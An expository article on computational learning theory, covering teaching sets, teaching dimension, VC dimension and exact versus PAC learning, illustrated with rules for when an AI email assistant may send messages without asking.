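# How many labelled examples it takes to specify a rule: teaching dimension, exact learning and AI behaviour

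## Specifying a rule by labelled examples: the basic model

Specifying a rule by labelled examples means showing a learner situations, each with the correct answer yes or no, and letting it work out the rule. Developers do this with AI systems when they give examples of when to do something and when not to. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how much data and computing time learning takes, studies how many examples are needed to rule out every possible rule but one. The number can range from one or two to the total number of possible situations. It depends largely on who picks the examples and which rules were possible at the start.

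### The email rule

Suppose a developer wants an AI office assistant that writes and sends email to send a message without asking only if the recipient is known, the message has no attachment and the user has approved the draft. The assistant registers ten yes/no features of every message, including these three. The other seven don't affect the rule: whether it is office hours, and whether the message is a reply, contains a link, mentions money, goes to several people, is flagged "urgent" or is in English.

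A situation is one complete setting of the ten features, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 situations. A rule is a function that labels every situation yes or no (mostly called a "concept" or "hypothesis" in the literature). The target is the rule the developer has in mind. Seven of the features are irrelevant to it and can take any values, so it labels 2^7 = 128 situations yes and the remaining 896 no. An example is a situation together with its correct label, such as "known recipient, no attachment, approved draft, office hours, and so on" with the label yes.

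With two possible labels for each of 1,024 situations, there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. The rule class is the set of rules the learner considers possible before seeing any examples. It is much smaller than the full set if the learner expects a checklist, a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold". For each of the ten features, a checklist can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the feature, so the class contains 3^10 = 59,049 rules, one of which is the target. This count leaves out the rule that forbids every message.

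### How examples remove rules

Suppose the developer first shows a message that has a known recipient, no attachment and an approved draft, was sent in office hours, and has some setting of the other six features. The developer labels it yes. A checklist agrees with this example only if, for each feature, it either ignores the feature or requires the value this message has. That leaves two options for each of the ten features, or 1,024 checklists, so this one example eliminates the other 58,025.

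The second example is the same message with a file attached, labelled no. Half of the 1,024 surviving checklists ignore attachments and would permit the message, so this example removes them and leaves 512. The third example is the first message again, sent outside office hours and labelled yes. It removes every checklist that requires office hours and leaves 256. If the developer then adds a message with an attachment to an unknown recipient, correctly labelled no, it removes nothing, because all 256 remaining checklists already forbid attachments. The same example would have removed 1,024 checklists if it had come first. The number of checklists an example removes depends on which ones remain when it is added, but the final set is the same in any order.

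A consistent learner is one that may output any rule in the class that agrees with all the examples seen. After the three useful examples above, it might output "no attachment" as the whole rule or a checklist with nine conditions, since both fit the examples. The developer has therefore not yet specified the rule, which a well-chosen set of five examples would have done, as a later section explains.

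The three examples still settle about half of the situations. All 256 surviving checklists forbid attachments, so they all answer no on the 512 situations with an attachment. They also all answer yes on the two messages labelled yes, which leaves 510 situations open. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* shows the same effect in a smaller task, learning on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six weather features give 96 kinds of day and 973 rules of the checklist form, here including the rule "never". Four examples cut the 973 rules to six. On some days that no example covered, all six rules give the same answer, and the learner can label such a day as confidently as if it had already found the target. On other days the six rules split evenly, so those days are worth asking about because either answer would rule out three of them.

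All of this depends on the restriction to checklists. Without it, the class contains all 2^1024 rules, and the first example removes exactly half of them. But the surviving rules always split evenly on any situation the developer has not shown, whatever examples came before. For each surviving rule that labels the situation yes, there is another that labels it no and is identical everywhere else. This second rule agrees with every example seen so far, so it survives too. Each example therefore settles only the situation it labels. After 1,023 different examples, two rules remain, and they differ on the one situation still unlabelled. A learner without prior assumptions has, in the words of Mitchell's chapter, "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

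Generalising from examples always relies on an assumption about which rules are possible, and that assumption can be wrong. If Aldo enjoys his sport on sunny and cloudy days but not on rainy ones, three examples that differ only in the sky eliminate every checklist in the class, because none can express "sunny or cloudy". This failure is detectable because no checklist remains. The problem is harder to notice when the examples never test the part of the target that the class cannot express. If the developer also wants to let the assistant send anything to the user's own address, but shows no such message, a checklist will fit every example and still be the wrong rule. A single wrong label also eliminates the target, and no later example can restore it.

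### Who picks the examples, and what counts as success

The developer in the story above chose the messages deliberately. Examples can also come at the learner's request, or at random, as they would if the assistant watched its user's outgoing mail. The number of examples needed differs greatly between these three arrangements. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare them on a single task, in which the learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers at or above the cut-off get the label yes.

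To locate the cut-off to within a thousandth, a learner given numbers drawn evenly at random needs on the order of 1,000 examples, because the gap between neighbouring examples is about 1/n after n draws and the cut-off could lie anywhere between the highest no and the lowest yes. A learner that chooses its own numbers needs about ten, because it can ask about the midpoint of the interval still in doubt and halve the interval with every answer. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two, a no just below it and a yes just above. Two are still enough for an accuracy of a millionth, because the teacher can move the pair closer together.

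Zhu and colleagues argue that a teacher who already knows a rule may still need examples to teach it, because knowing a rule is different from being able to convey it directly. A geologist can tell igneous rock from sedimentary rock but can't copy that judgement into a student's head. She can, however, choose which rocks to show. People can also recognise the right answer in every case without being able to write down a formula for it. For example, a developer may know an improper email on sight but be unable to write a definition that works on real mail.

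*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the two kinds of question a learner can ask that matter most here. Its example is poker, where the target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents one pair and asks for its label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and either hears that it is right or receives a pair of hands on which it is wrong. For the assistant, a membership query would be "may I send this message?" and an equivalence query would be "is the rule that I may send anything without an attachment?"

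Angluin also distinguishes two standards of success, exact identification and PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In exact identification, the learner gets one final guess, which must agree with the target on every situation. PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes a fixed source of random situations. A rule's error is the probability that the rule and the target give different labels to the next situation from that source. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a rule with error at most ε. Sample complexity is the number of random examples that suffices for a given ε and δ.

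For the email rule, the two standards can give very different results. Take the checklist "known recipient, no attachment", which omits the user's approval. It goes wrong only on unapproved drafts that meet the other two conditions. If those make up one message in a thousand, the checklist has an error of 0.001 and passes at ε = 0.01, though it lacks a condition the developer may care about more than the others. In *VC Theory Overview*, an introduction for AI alignment researchers, Skalse (2023) points out that a PAC learner may never propose the correct rule, even with unlimited data. Skalse also notes that the guarantee assumes situations come from the same source in training and in use. If users begin to leave more drafts unapproved, the error of 0.001 no longer holds.

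### Teaching sets and teaching dimension

The central object in exact identification with a teacher is the teaching set, a set of labelled examples consistent with the target rule and no other rule in the class. Take a simpler family of rules than the checklists, in which the assistant may send files of up to *k* megabytes without asking, and both *k* and the file sizes are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The examples "2 megabytes: yes" and "8 megabytes: no" leave six rules, *k* = 2 to *k* = 7, so they are not a teaching set for any of them. The examples "4 megabytes: yes" and "5 megabytes: no" leave only *k* = 4, so they are a teaching set for that rule.

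Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the size of such sets into a measure of a whole class. For each rule *c* in the class *C*, take the smallest teaching set; then take the rule for which that smallest set is largest:

TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of ( min |*T*| over all teaching sets *T* for *c* )

The teaching dimension of a class is the number of well-chosen examples needed to specify its hardest rule. In the file-size class, *k* = 10 needs only the example "10 megabytes: yes", and *k* = 0 needs only "1 megabyte: no". Every other rule needs two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2. For the class of all 2^1024 email rules it is 1,024, because if any situation is left out, two rules that differ only on that situation will both fit the examples. A particular rule may need far fewer examples than the teaching dimension of its class.

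The examples must lead every consistent learner to the target, not just one clever learner. Goldman and Kearns imposed this requirement to prevent collusion, in which teacher and learner agree in advance on a code that conveys the target through the choice of examples instead of their labels. For example, a teacher and learner could number the 59,049 checklists and agree that the first two messages shown, in order, stand for a number. There are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 ordered pairs, more than enough to give each checklist its own. Two examples would then identify any checklist, and the learner could ignore the labels. A learner that didn't know the code, and only discarded rules that disagreed with the examples, would be left with many possible rules.

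Requiring success with every consistent learner still assumes that the learner makes no mistakes when ruling out rules. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops that assumption. In its example, the number 27 is labelled yes, which should rule out "prime number" as the target, but the learner has a 10% chance of mistaking 27 for a prime and keeping the rule. The goal must then be weakened from certainty that the learner identifies the target to a good chance that it chooses a rule close to it.

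For random examples, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of situations that the class can label in every possible way. The file-size class has VC dimension 1. Any single size from 1 to 10 can be labelled yes or no, depending on *k*, but no two sizes can take all four combinations of labels, because no rule permits 7 megabytes and forbids 3. The VC dimension of the unrestricted email class is 1,024. For the checklists it is at most 15, because labelling *d* situations in every way takes 2^*d* different rules, and there are only 59,049 checklists, fewer than 2^16. As Skalse explains, the VC dimension determines how many random examples PAC learning needs, up to constants and the dependence on ε and δ. That bound does not involve the teaching dimension.

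### Where the ideas came from

Several groups arrived at the teaching set within about two years. Shinohara and Miyano (1990) called it a "key" in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, a Kyushu University report that became a journal article in 1991. They distinguished classes that at least one learner can master from selected examples, for which a code is enough, from classes "teachable by examples", for which a moderate number of examples leads every consistent learner to the target. A moderate number is one that grows at most polynomially with the length of the situations' descriptions.

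Goldman and Kearns presented their work at a conference in August 1991 and published the journal version in 1995. The work grew out of a study by Goldman, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire, in which a learner predicts each label before hearing it and a helpful teacher picks the situations. In that setting, the maximum number of mistakes a consistent learner can make with the best teacher equals the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns thanked Manfred Warmuth for the definition and credited Shinohara and Miyano with reaching the same framework independently.

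In *On Exact Specification by Examples*, Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) called the size of a rule's smallest teaching set its specification number. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest specification number of any rule in it. They mainly studied rules that give each feature a weight and label a situation yes when the total is high enough. They proved that each of these rules has exactly one smallest teaching set, so a teacher using as few examples as possible has no choice about which ones to show.

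## How a teaching set rules out every alternative

A developer who knows the class can find a smallest teaching set by listing which rules each possible example would remove, then looking for the fewest examples that together remove every rule but the target. Suppose the assistant considers only five rules possible, and there are three messages to label.

| Send without asking only if | A: approved draft to a colleague, with a file | B: unapproved draft to a colleague, no file | C: approved draft to a stranger, no file |
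|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | yes | no | yes |
| "colleague" | yes | yes | no |
| "no file" | no | yes | yes |
| "approved, colleague" | yes | no | no |
| "approved, no file" | no | no | yes |

If the target rule is "approved", message A, labelled yes, removes "no file" and "approved, no file". Message B, labelled no, removes "colleague" and "no file". Message C, labelled yes, removes "colleague" and "approved, colleague". No single message removes all four wrong rules, but A and C together do, so the smallest teaching set has two examples. Each of the other four rules also needs two, so the teaching dimension is 2.

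If the assistant also considers the rule "send everything", which labels all three messages yes, then A and C no longer specify "approved", because "send everything" agrees with both. Only B removes "send everything", only C removes "approved, colleague" and only A removes "approved, no file", so the target now needs all three. Whenever a wrong rule differs from the target on only one situation, every teaching set must contain that situation. A target with many such near neighbours therefore needs many examples.

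### Finding the smallest set

Goldman and Kearns proved that finding a smallest teaching set is the same problem as minimum set cover, which is to choose the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every object in a collection. Here the objects are the |C| − 1 wrong rules, and each situation has a set containing the wrong rules it would remove.

Minimum set cover is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Manurangsi (2023), in *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension*, retells Shinohara and Miyano's hardness proof using a network problem. Suppose a county wants every town to have a fire station or border a town that has one, and wants to build as few stations as possible. Each town is a situation, and the target labels every town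 yes. For each town *u*, there is another rule that labels *u* and its neighbours no and all other towns yes. Showing town *v* with the label yes rules out the rule for *u* exactly when a station in *v* would serve *u*. A smallest teaching set for the target is therefore a smallest set of station sites, so a fast method for finding smallest teaching sets would also solve the fire station problem, which is NP-hard.

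A practical substitute is the greedy method, which always adds the example that removes the most remaining wrong rules. It doesn't always find the smallest set. In the five-rule table, every message removes two rules at the start, so a greedy teacher may begin with B and then need both A and C. But the number of extra examples is limited. If *k* examples are enough to remove all the wrong rules, then at any stage one of those *k* removes at least 1/*k* of the wrong rules that remain, and the greedy choice removes at least as many. Each greedy choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of them, and the number left drops below one after at most *k* · ln(|C| − 1) examples, rounded up. For the 59,049 checklists, the logarithm is just under 11, so the greedy method never uses more than 11 times as many examples as necessary.

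These results treat the class as a table with a row for every rule, which for the checklists would have about 60 million entries. Goldman and Kearns point out that rules usually have a short description instead. For several such classes, including checklists, they construct a smallest teaching set directly from the description, without any search.

### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

In the five-rule class the VC dimension is also 2, because the rules label messages A and B in all four possible ways. Goldman and Kearns constructed two classes to show that either number can be far larger than the other.

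In their first class, one rule permits every message, and for each message *x* another rule permits everything except *x*. With 1,024 messages there are 1,025 rules. If the target is "permit everything", the example "*x*: yes" removes only the rule whose exception is *x*, so the developer has to show all 1,024 messages. This is |C| − 1, the highest teaching dimension a class of |C| rules can have, since one example per wrong rule is always enough. The VC dimension is only 1, because no rule labels two messages "no".

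The gap comes from the two standards of success. A learner that guesses "permit everything" is wrong on at most one message, and if that message is common, it will soon appear in a random sample. A few examples are therefore enough to be approximately right, but the learner must check every message to be certain that no exception exists.

The other class gives each rule a message that it alone permits, plus a few shared messages whose labels spell out the rule's number in binary. With four rules there are six messages. Rule 2, which is 10 in binary, permits its own message and the first of the two shared ones, and forbids the other four. With 1,024 rules there are ten shared messages, which take all 1,024 combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is 10. This equals log₂|C|, the maximum for a class of this size. The teaching dimension is 1, because a rule's own message, labelled yes, rules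 out the other 1,023 rules. Any consistent learner therefore reaches the target from that one example, without colluding with the teacher.

One inequality does connect the two measures. If the VC dimension is *d*, there are *d* situations that the class can label in all 2^*d* ways. Showing these with the target's labels removes at least one rule for each of the other 2^*d* − 1 labellings. At most |C| − 2^*d* wrong rules remain, and one example each deals with them, so

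TD(*C*) ≤ *d* + |C| − 2^*d*.

For the class with at most one exception, the inequality gives 1 + 1,025 − 2 = 1,024, which is the exact value. For most classes, |C| is so much larger than 2^*d* that the inequality is of little use.

### What removing a single rule does

If the learner in the one-exception class knows from the start that there is an exception, "permit everything" is no longer a possible rule. The teaching dimension then falls from 1,024 to 1, because the example "*x*: no" leaves only the rule whose exception is *x*. Goldman and Kearns proved a general version: if a class has teaching dimension |C| − *k*, removing some single rule brings it down to *k* or less. By contrast, removing a rule never lowers the VC dimension by more than one. In *Witness sets* (2009), Cohen, Randriam and Zémor describe the same jump in the opposite direction. If each rule permits exactly one of *n*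 situations, one example is enough to specify any rule, but if "never" is added to the class, specifying it takes *n* examples.

Removing the rule lets a developer whose target has an exception use fewer examples. It doesn't help a developer who wants the assistant to send everything, because the removed rule is that developer's target. That developer needs a learner that doesn't consider isolated exceptions possible, and getting one requires changing the rule class rather than choosing better examples.

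Another way around the difficulty, which Goldman and Kearns suggest, is to teach a neighbouring rule and then list the situations where it differs from the target. The developer would show "*x*: no" and then add "but in fact *x* is fine too", which takes two steps instead of 1,024. But the second step isn't a labelled example, and a consistent learner would have discarded the target after the first. Goldman and Kearns consider it a defect of their model that it makes such a seemingly easy rule so hard to teach. The recursive teaching dimension, explained in a later section, was one response to this defect.

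### Classes closed under exclusive-or

For some classes, a developer needs no skill in choosing examples. The exclusive-or of two rules labels a situation yes when exactly one of the two rules does. A class is closed under exclusive-or if it contains the exclusive-or of any two of its rules. Parity rules form such a class. Each parity rule picks some of the ten email features and permits a message when an odd number of them are present. The exclusive-or of the parity rule for "reply" and "link" and the one for "link" and "money" is the parity rule for "reply" and "money", because "link" cancels out.

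Goldman and Kearns showed that in such a class, every example that eliminates any of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them. Let *f* be the target and *g* a wrong rule that still fits the examples so far, and suppose the next example is a situation *x* on which they disagree. Take any remaining rule *h* that agrees with *f* on *x*, and form the exclusive-or of *f*, *g* and *h*, which labels a situation yes when exactly one or all three of them do.

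- On the earlier examples *f*, *g* and *h* all give the same label, so the combined rule gives that label too. It was therefore still in the running.
- On *x* the labels of *f* and *h* cancel, which leaves the label of *g*. That label is wrong, so the new example removes the combined rule.

Different choices of *h* give different combined rules, so the example rules out at least as many rules as it leaves. After at most log₂|C| examples, only the target remains. That is ten examples for the 1,024 parity rules. The one-exception class has just one more rule, but it isn't closed under exclusive-or and needs 1,024 examples.

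The class of all 2^1024 email rules is also closed under exclusive-or, but the base-2 logarithm of its size is still large, at 1,024, the total number of situations. The class of checklists is not closed under exclusive-or, because combining "known recipient" with "approved draft" in this way gives "exactly one of the two", which no checklist can express.

### A lower bound from counting

The size of a class alone sets a minimum for its teaching dimension. Suppose every rule in the class has a teaching set of at most *m* examples. Two rules can't share a teaching set, because a set that fits both specifies neither. Each of the |X| situations can carry either label, so there are 2|X| possible examples and at most (2|X|)^*m* lists of *m* examples. A shorter teaching set can fill up its list by repeating an example. Since every rule needs a list of its own,

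|C| ≤ (2|X|)^*m*, and therefore *m* ≥ log|C| / log(2|X|).

For the email assistant, 2|X| is 2,048, or 2^11. With 59,049 checklists, the lower bound is 15.8/11, or about 1.4, so some checklist needs at least two examples. The prearranged code described earlier needed only two, but the true teaching dimension is 11, as the next section shows. The bound assumes only that different rules come with different examples, so it applies to codes as well as to consistent learners. Ruling out codes raises the number of examples needed for this class from 2 to 11.

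For the class of all 2^1024 rules, the bound gives a minimum of 94 examples, but the true figure is 1,024. The bound is loose partly because it counts the same set in every possible order. *Witness Sets and Isolation*, a chapter of Stasys Jukna's textbook *Extremal Combinatorics*, counts unordered sets instead and gets |C| ≤ 2^*m* times the number of ways to choose *m* situations out of |X|. Cohen and colleagues proved that 2√*m* can replace the factor 2^*m* as long as *m* is at most half of |X|. Their version raises the minimum for this class from 94 to about 500, which is still only about half the true figure.

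The bound applies to the hardest rule in the class, and a particular target can need far fewer examples. For example, a class made up of every rule that forbids one given message, plus a single rule that permits it, has 2^1023 + 1 rules. Some rule in this class needs at least 94 examples, but the rule that permits the message needs only one, that message labelled yes. Few rules can have such small teaching sets, because at most (2|X|)^*m* rules in any class have teaching sets of *m* examples or fewer. This limit also matters for the enormous classes that neural networks can represent.

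### Hardest, average and easiest rules

The teaching dimension describes only the hardest rule, and the other rules may need far fewer examples. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) includes a small illustration with 13 rules on five situations. The easiest rule needs one example, the hardest needs all five, and the average is about 3.1. The hardest is "no to everything", which has five neighbours that each differ from it on one situation. The gap is wider in the one-exception class, where one rule needs 1,024 examples and the other 1,024 rules need one each, so the average is just under two.

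The average is not always so low. In *Witness sets for families of binary vectors* (1996), Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues proved that it never exceeds a constant times √|C|, and that some classes come close to this. Jukna's chapter gives a construction from finite geometry, with equally many points and lines. Every line has *p* + 1 points, every point lies on *p* + 1 lines, and any two lines meet in one point. The points are the situations. Each line has a rule that labels only its points yes, and each point has a rule that labels only that point yes. Two points labelled yes specify a line. Specifying a single point takes *p* + 2 examples, a yes on the point itself and a no on another point of each line through it. The average is therefore (*p* + 4)/2, which grows without limit as *p* does, even though the VC dimension stays at 2. The VC dimension is no higher because no rule contains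 exactly two of three points on a line, or all of three points that aren't on one.

The easiest rule to teach in any class has a teaching set of at most log₂|C| examples, by a halving argument that *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) traces to earlier work. Each step picks a situation on which the remaining rules disagree and keeps the smaller of the two groups, which at least halves the number of rules. This repeats until one rule is left. The procedure determines which rule that is, so it doesn't help a developer who already has a target in mind.

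The VC dimension *d* matters in the theory because it limits how many examples are needed to teach the easiest rule in a class. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) gives the best known limit, a constant times *d*², and lists as open the conjecture that a constant times *d* is enough. The paper also shows why simple halving, which always adds the labelled point that leaves the fewest rules, won't settle the conjecture. For some classes of rectangles in the plane, with VC dimension at most 4, this method produces teaching sets that grow with log|C|, although much smaller ones exist.

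When the VC dimension is high, even the rule that is easiest to teach can require many examples. A Latin square is an *n* × *n* grid in which each of *n* symbols appears once in every row and every column. *Teaching dimension, VC dimension, and critical sets in Latin squares* (2016) proves that for large *n*, singling out any such square takes at least *n*²/10,000 examples, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of cells.

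## How many examples restricted Boolean rules need

Goldman and Kearns's method for teaching checklists is simplest when a checklist can only require features to be present. Such checklists are called monotone conjunctions. Suppose the assistant registers "no attachment" as a feature instead of "attachment", so that the email rule requires three features and ignores the other seven. The developer first shows a message with only the three required features, labelled yes. This rules out every checklist that requires any of the other seven. The developer then shows three more messages, labelled no, each missing a different required feature but otherwise identical to the first. These show that the rule requires all three features.

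A rule with *r* conditions therefore takes *r* + 1 examples. A rule that requires all *n* features doesn't need the yes example, because there are no irrelevant features to rule out. In general, the number of examples is min(*r* + 1, *n*).

### Five examples for the email rule

The checklists from the first section can also require a feature to be absent. If the only message labelled yes contains no link, the learner can't tell whether the rule forbids links or ignores them. A second yes example, with all seven irrelevant features reversed, shows that the rule ignores all seven.

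| Message | Known recipient | Attachment | Approved | Other seven features | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | all no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | all yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | all no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | all no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | all no | no |

Message 1 leaves 1,024 of the 59,049 checklists. Message 2 leaves eight, because a surviving checklist must ignore the seven features that changed but can include any combination of the three conditions. Messages 3, 4 and 5 each remove the half of the remaining checklists that lack one of the conditions, leaving four, then two, then only the target.

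Four examples are too few to single out the target checklist. If only one message is labelled yes, the checklist that fixes all ten features as in that message permits nothing else, so it fits every example without being the target. If no message is labelled yes, a checklist built the same way from any message the target permits also fits. The developer therefore needs at least two yes examples. The checklist "known recipient, no attachment", which drops the user's approval, differs from the target only on unapproved messages that meet the other two conditions, so the developer must also show one of these, labelled no. The other two conditions each require a no example for the same reason. Each of these messages must fail exactly one condition, so one message can't cover two conditions. That requires three no examples, so the developer needs at least five examples in all.

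By the same argument, a set of five examples works exactly when the two yes examples are opposites on all seven irrelevant features and each no example fails exactly one condition, a different one each time. The no examples can take any values on the irrelevant features, so there are 64 × 128³ such sets, about 134 million. None includes a message that fails two conditions, such as an unapproved draft to a stranger. A developer who collects typical bad emails may get only messages that fail several conditions, and the learner then can't tell which conditions matter.

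In general, a checklist with *r* conditions on *n* features takes min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples. A checklist with three conditions takes five examples even if the assistant registers a thousand features, because one reversed message shows that all the other features are irrelevant. With ten features, the hardest checklists have nine or ten conditions and take 11 examples, so the teaching dimension is 11. A learner who knows that the examples were chosen to help can learn the rule from two, as a later section explains. Goldman and Kearns note that rules of the form "at least one of these conditions holds" take the same numbers of examples, with the labels swapped.

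### Adding the rule "never send"

Adding "never send" to the 59,049 checklists raises the teaching dimension from 11 to 1,024. For every message, some checklist with ten conditions permits only that message, so the developer has to show every message to teach "never send", as with "permit everything" in the one-exception class.

The other rules need no more examples than before, since each of their teaching sets contains a yes example, which rules out "never send". The average over the class rises only from 8.65 examples to 8.67. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, point out that many classes contain "never" together with every rule that permits a single situation. They conclude that the teaching dimension is not a very interesting measure for such classes.

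If the class leaves out "never send", a developer can't teach the learner a complete ban. After 1,023 messages labelled no, a learner that considers only checklists must conclude that the assistant may send the one remaining message.

The difficulty disappears if checklists can only require features to be present. Every such checklist permits the message that has all ten features, so labelling that one message no leaves only "never send". Including "never send" among the possible rules raises the teaching dimension from 10 to 11, because the rule that requires all ten features now needs a yes example to distinguish it from "never send". With ordinary checklists, "never send" takes many more examples to teach because the learner doesn't know in advance which value of each feature counts in favour of sending.

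### Boxes and decision lists

Some features are numbers, such as a meeting's start time and its number of participants. Suppose the assistant may book a meeting without asking when the start time is between 9 and 16 o'clock and there are two to six participants. On a grid of hours and participants, the permitted meetings form a rectangle. Goldman and Kearns teach it with two opposite corners labelled yes, here 9 o'clock with two people and 16 o'clock with six. They also show the points just outside the rectangle next to each of these corners, labelled no: 8 o'clock with two people, 9 o'clock with one, 17 o'clock with six and 16 o'clock with seven. The yes examples ensure that the learner's rectangle is at least as large as the target, and the no examples ensure that it is no larger.

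With *d* numerical features, the rectangle becomes a box with 2*d* sides, and the teaching dimension is 2 + 2*d*. It takes two yes examples because a single one would also fit the box that contains only that point, and 2*d* no examples because each can rule out extending the box on only one side. The total doesn't depend on how finely the grid divides the scale. A checklist is a box on a grid where every feature has two values. Each of its *r* conditions leaves only one side where the box could be extended, so a checklist takes *r* + 2 examples instead of 2 + 2*r*. Adding "never" to the boxes has the same effect as before, because a box can consist of a single point.

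Decision lists allow exceptions, as in "if the message has an attachment, don't send it; otherwise, if it is urgent, send it; otherwise, if it contains a link, don't send it; otherwise, if it is a reply, send it; otherwise, don't send it." Goldman and Kearns study monotone decision lists, where each step checks whether one feature is present and the answer is no for a message with none of the features.

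The developer first shows one message with each feature alone, to teach the answer attached to that feature. This takes four examples for four features. The other examples teach the order of the list. Each contains one feature together with all later features that have the opposite answer. A message with an attachment that is also urgent and a reply gets a no, so attachment comes before urgent and reply. An urgent message with a link gets a yes, so urgent comes before link. A reply with a link gets a no, so link comes before reply. That makes seven examples for four features and 2*n* − 1 for *n* features. The teaching dimension is at least *n*, because each example shows only the answer attached to the one feature that decides it.

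### Several ways to qualify

Many rules offer alternatives. One such rule is to send a message if the recipient is known and the user has approved the draft, or if the message is a reply and it is office hours. Logicians call an OR of several ANDs a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each AND is a term. A monotone DNF can require features to be present but not absent. Goldman and Kearns teach each term of a monotone DNF as a separate checklist and leave out features that aren't in that term.

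For the rule above, the developer shows a message with only "known recipient" and "approved", labelled yes, and then two messages labelled no, each with just one of these features. Three more examples do the same for "reply" and "office hours". Every example for one term lacks something the other term requires, so the other term doesn't affect its label. A rule with *k* terms and *ℓ* conditions in total takes at most *ℓ* + *k* examples, which is six here.

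The learner must know that the rule has no more than *k* terms. None of the six messages is both urgent and about money, so a learner that allows a third term could add "urgent and mentions money" and still fit every example. Lee and colleagues give a construction that excludes extra terms. It keeps the "yes" examples, but each of its "no" examples has every feature except one from each term. Any monotone rule that permits a message the original rule rejects must also permit one of these "no" examples. The rule above has 2 × 2 = 4 of them, so the total is still six.

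The difference grows quickly as rules get larger, because the first construction adds the lengths of the terms and the second multiplies them. For example, suppose 30 features are divided into five terms of six conditions each. A learner that knows there are five terms needs at most 35 examples. If the learner allows a sixth term, the developer has to show at least 6⁵ = 7,776 messages. If the developer leaves out one of the no examples described above, the learner can add a sixth term that requires all 25 features present in that message, and the new rule differs from the target only on that message.

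Goldman and Kearns also allow terms that require a feature to be absent, provided that no feature appears twice in the rule. If the learner knows *k*, the teaching dimension then lies between *n* and *n* + 2*k*. They left open the case where the learner allows any monotone formula of moderate size, with ANDs and ORs nested in any way. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension of this class grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, with 100 features in 50 pairs, the rule "at least one pair is complete" is short, and so is every version of it with one extra term. By the multiplication above, teaching this rule takes at least 2⁵⁰ examples, about 10¹⁵.

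### The average DNF rule

Lee and colleagues proved that rules that have a DNF with at most *s* terms need, on average over all such rules, at most a constant times *ns* examples. This holds for monotone DNF and also for DNF whose terms can require absent features, for *s* up to a limit that grows exponentially with *n*.

The proof for monotone rules relies on counting. Goldman and Kearns's construction specifies a rule that needs *s* terms with at most (*n* + 1)*s* examples. Rules that need fewer terms may take all 2^*n* situations, but they are so rare that they add at most 4*s* to the average, which is therefore at most *s*(*n* + 5). They are rare because a randomly chosen term contains about half of the features, and one such term almost never contains another. Nearly every choice of *s* terms therefore gives a rule that can't be written with fewer.

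The proof is longer when terms can also require features to be absent, but its main method is the one used for the email rule. For most rules, each term permits two situations that differ on every feature the term ignores and whose permitted neighbours all satisfy that term. Lee and colleagues include both situations and all their forbidden neighbours in the teaching set. In a few rules, two overlapping or adjacent terms make this impossible, so the proof uses a teaching set that Balbach found in 2005 for rules with two terms.

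The gap between the average and the hardest rule can be huge. With 300 features and up to 16 monotone terms, the bound on the average is 4,880 examples, while a rule with 15 terms of 20 conditions each takes at least 20¹⁵, about 3 × 10¹⁹. But the average counts every rule in the class equally, and most of them are unlike anything a developer would want. A typical term here has between 125 and 175 conditions, so a typical rule forbids almost every message. A developer therefore can't use the average to work out how many examples a particular rule takes. In this class too, the rule with two pairs of conditions takes six examples, far below the average, and a rule that requires one complete pair out of 15 takes more than 32,000.

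Lee and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between the worst case and the average for rules that can be any function of at most *k* of the *n* features. In the worst case, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of *n*, but the average is about 2^*k* regardless of the number of irrelevant features. For *k* = 3, the email rule takes eight examples, one for each setting of its three relevant features. If one setting were missing, a rule with a different label for that setting would still fit the examples and depend on at most three features.

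### Weighted scores

Threshold rules, the rules from the first section that add up weights, each have exactly one smallest teaching set. *On Boolean threshold functions with minimum specification number* (Lozin, Zamaraev and colleagues, 2022) describes this set as the situations whose label one could change, without changing any other label, and still have a threshold rule.

The email rule is also a threshold rule, and specifying it within that class takes 512 examples instead of five. Suitable weights can forbid any one of the 128 permitted messages without changing any other label, so the developer must show all 128. The developer must also show the 3 × 128 = 384 messages that fail exactly one condition, because suitable weights can permit any one of them without changing any other label. Messages that fail two or three conditions aren't needed, because weights that permit one of them also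 permit some message that fails fewer conditions.

Among checklists, irrelevant features add almost no examples, but among threshold rules each one doubles the number needed. A checklist with conditions on all ten features takes only 11 examples. Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor (1995) proved in *On Specifying Boolean Functions by Labelled Examples* that this is the minimum for any threshold rule on ten features. In general, the minimum for *n* features is *n* + 1, and every nested rule that uses all *n* features needs exactly that many. A nested rule adds one feature at a time with "and" or "or", as in "approved, and either a known recipient or a reply in office hours".

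Anthony and colleagues conjectured that only nested rules reach the minimum. Lozin and colleagues disproved this. One of their counterexamples has four features with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and permits a message when the weights of the features present total at least 5. It takes only five examples to specify, the minimum for four features, but no nested formula expresses it. Nobody has yet described all the rules that reach the minimum.

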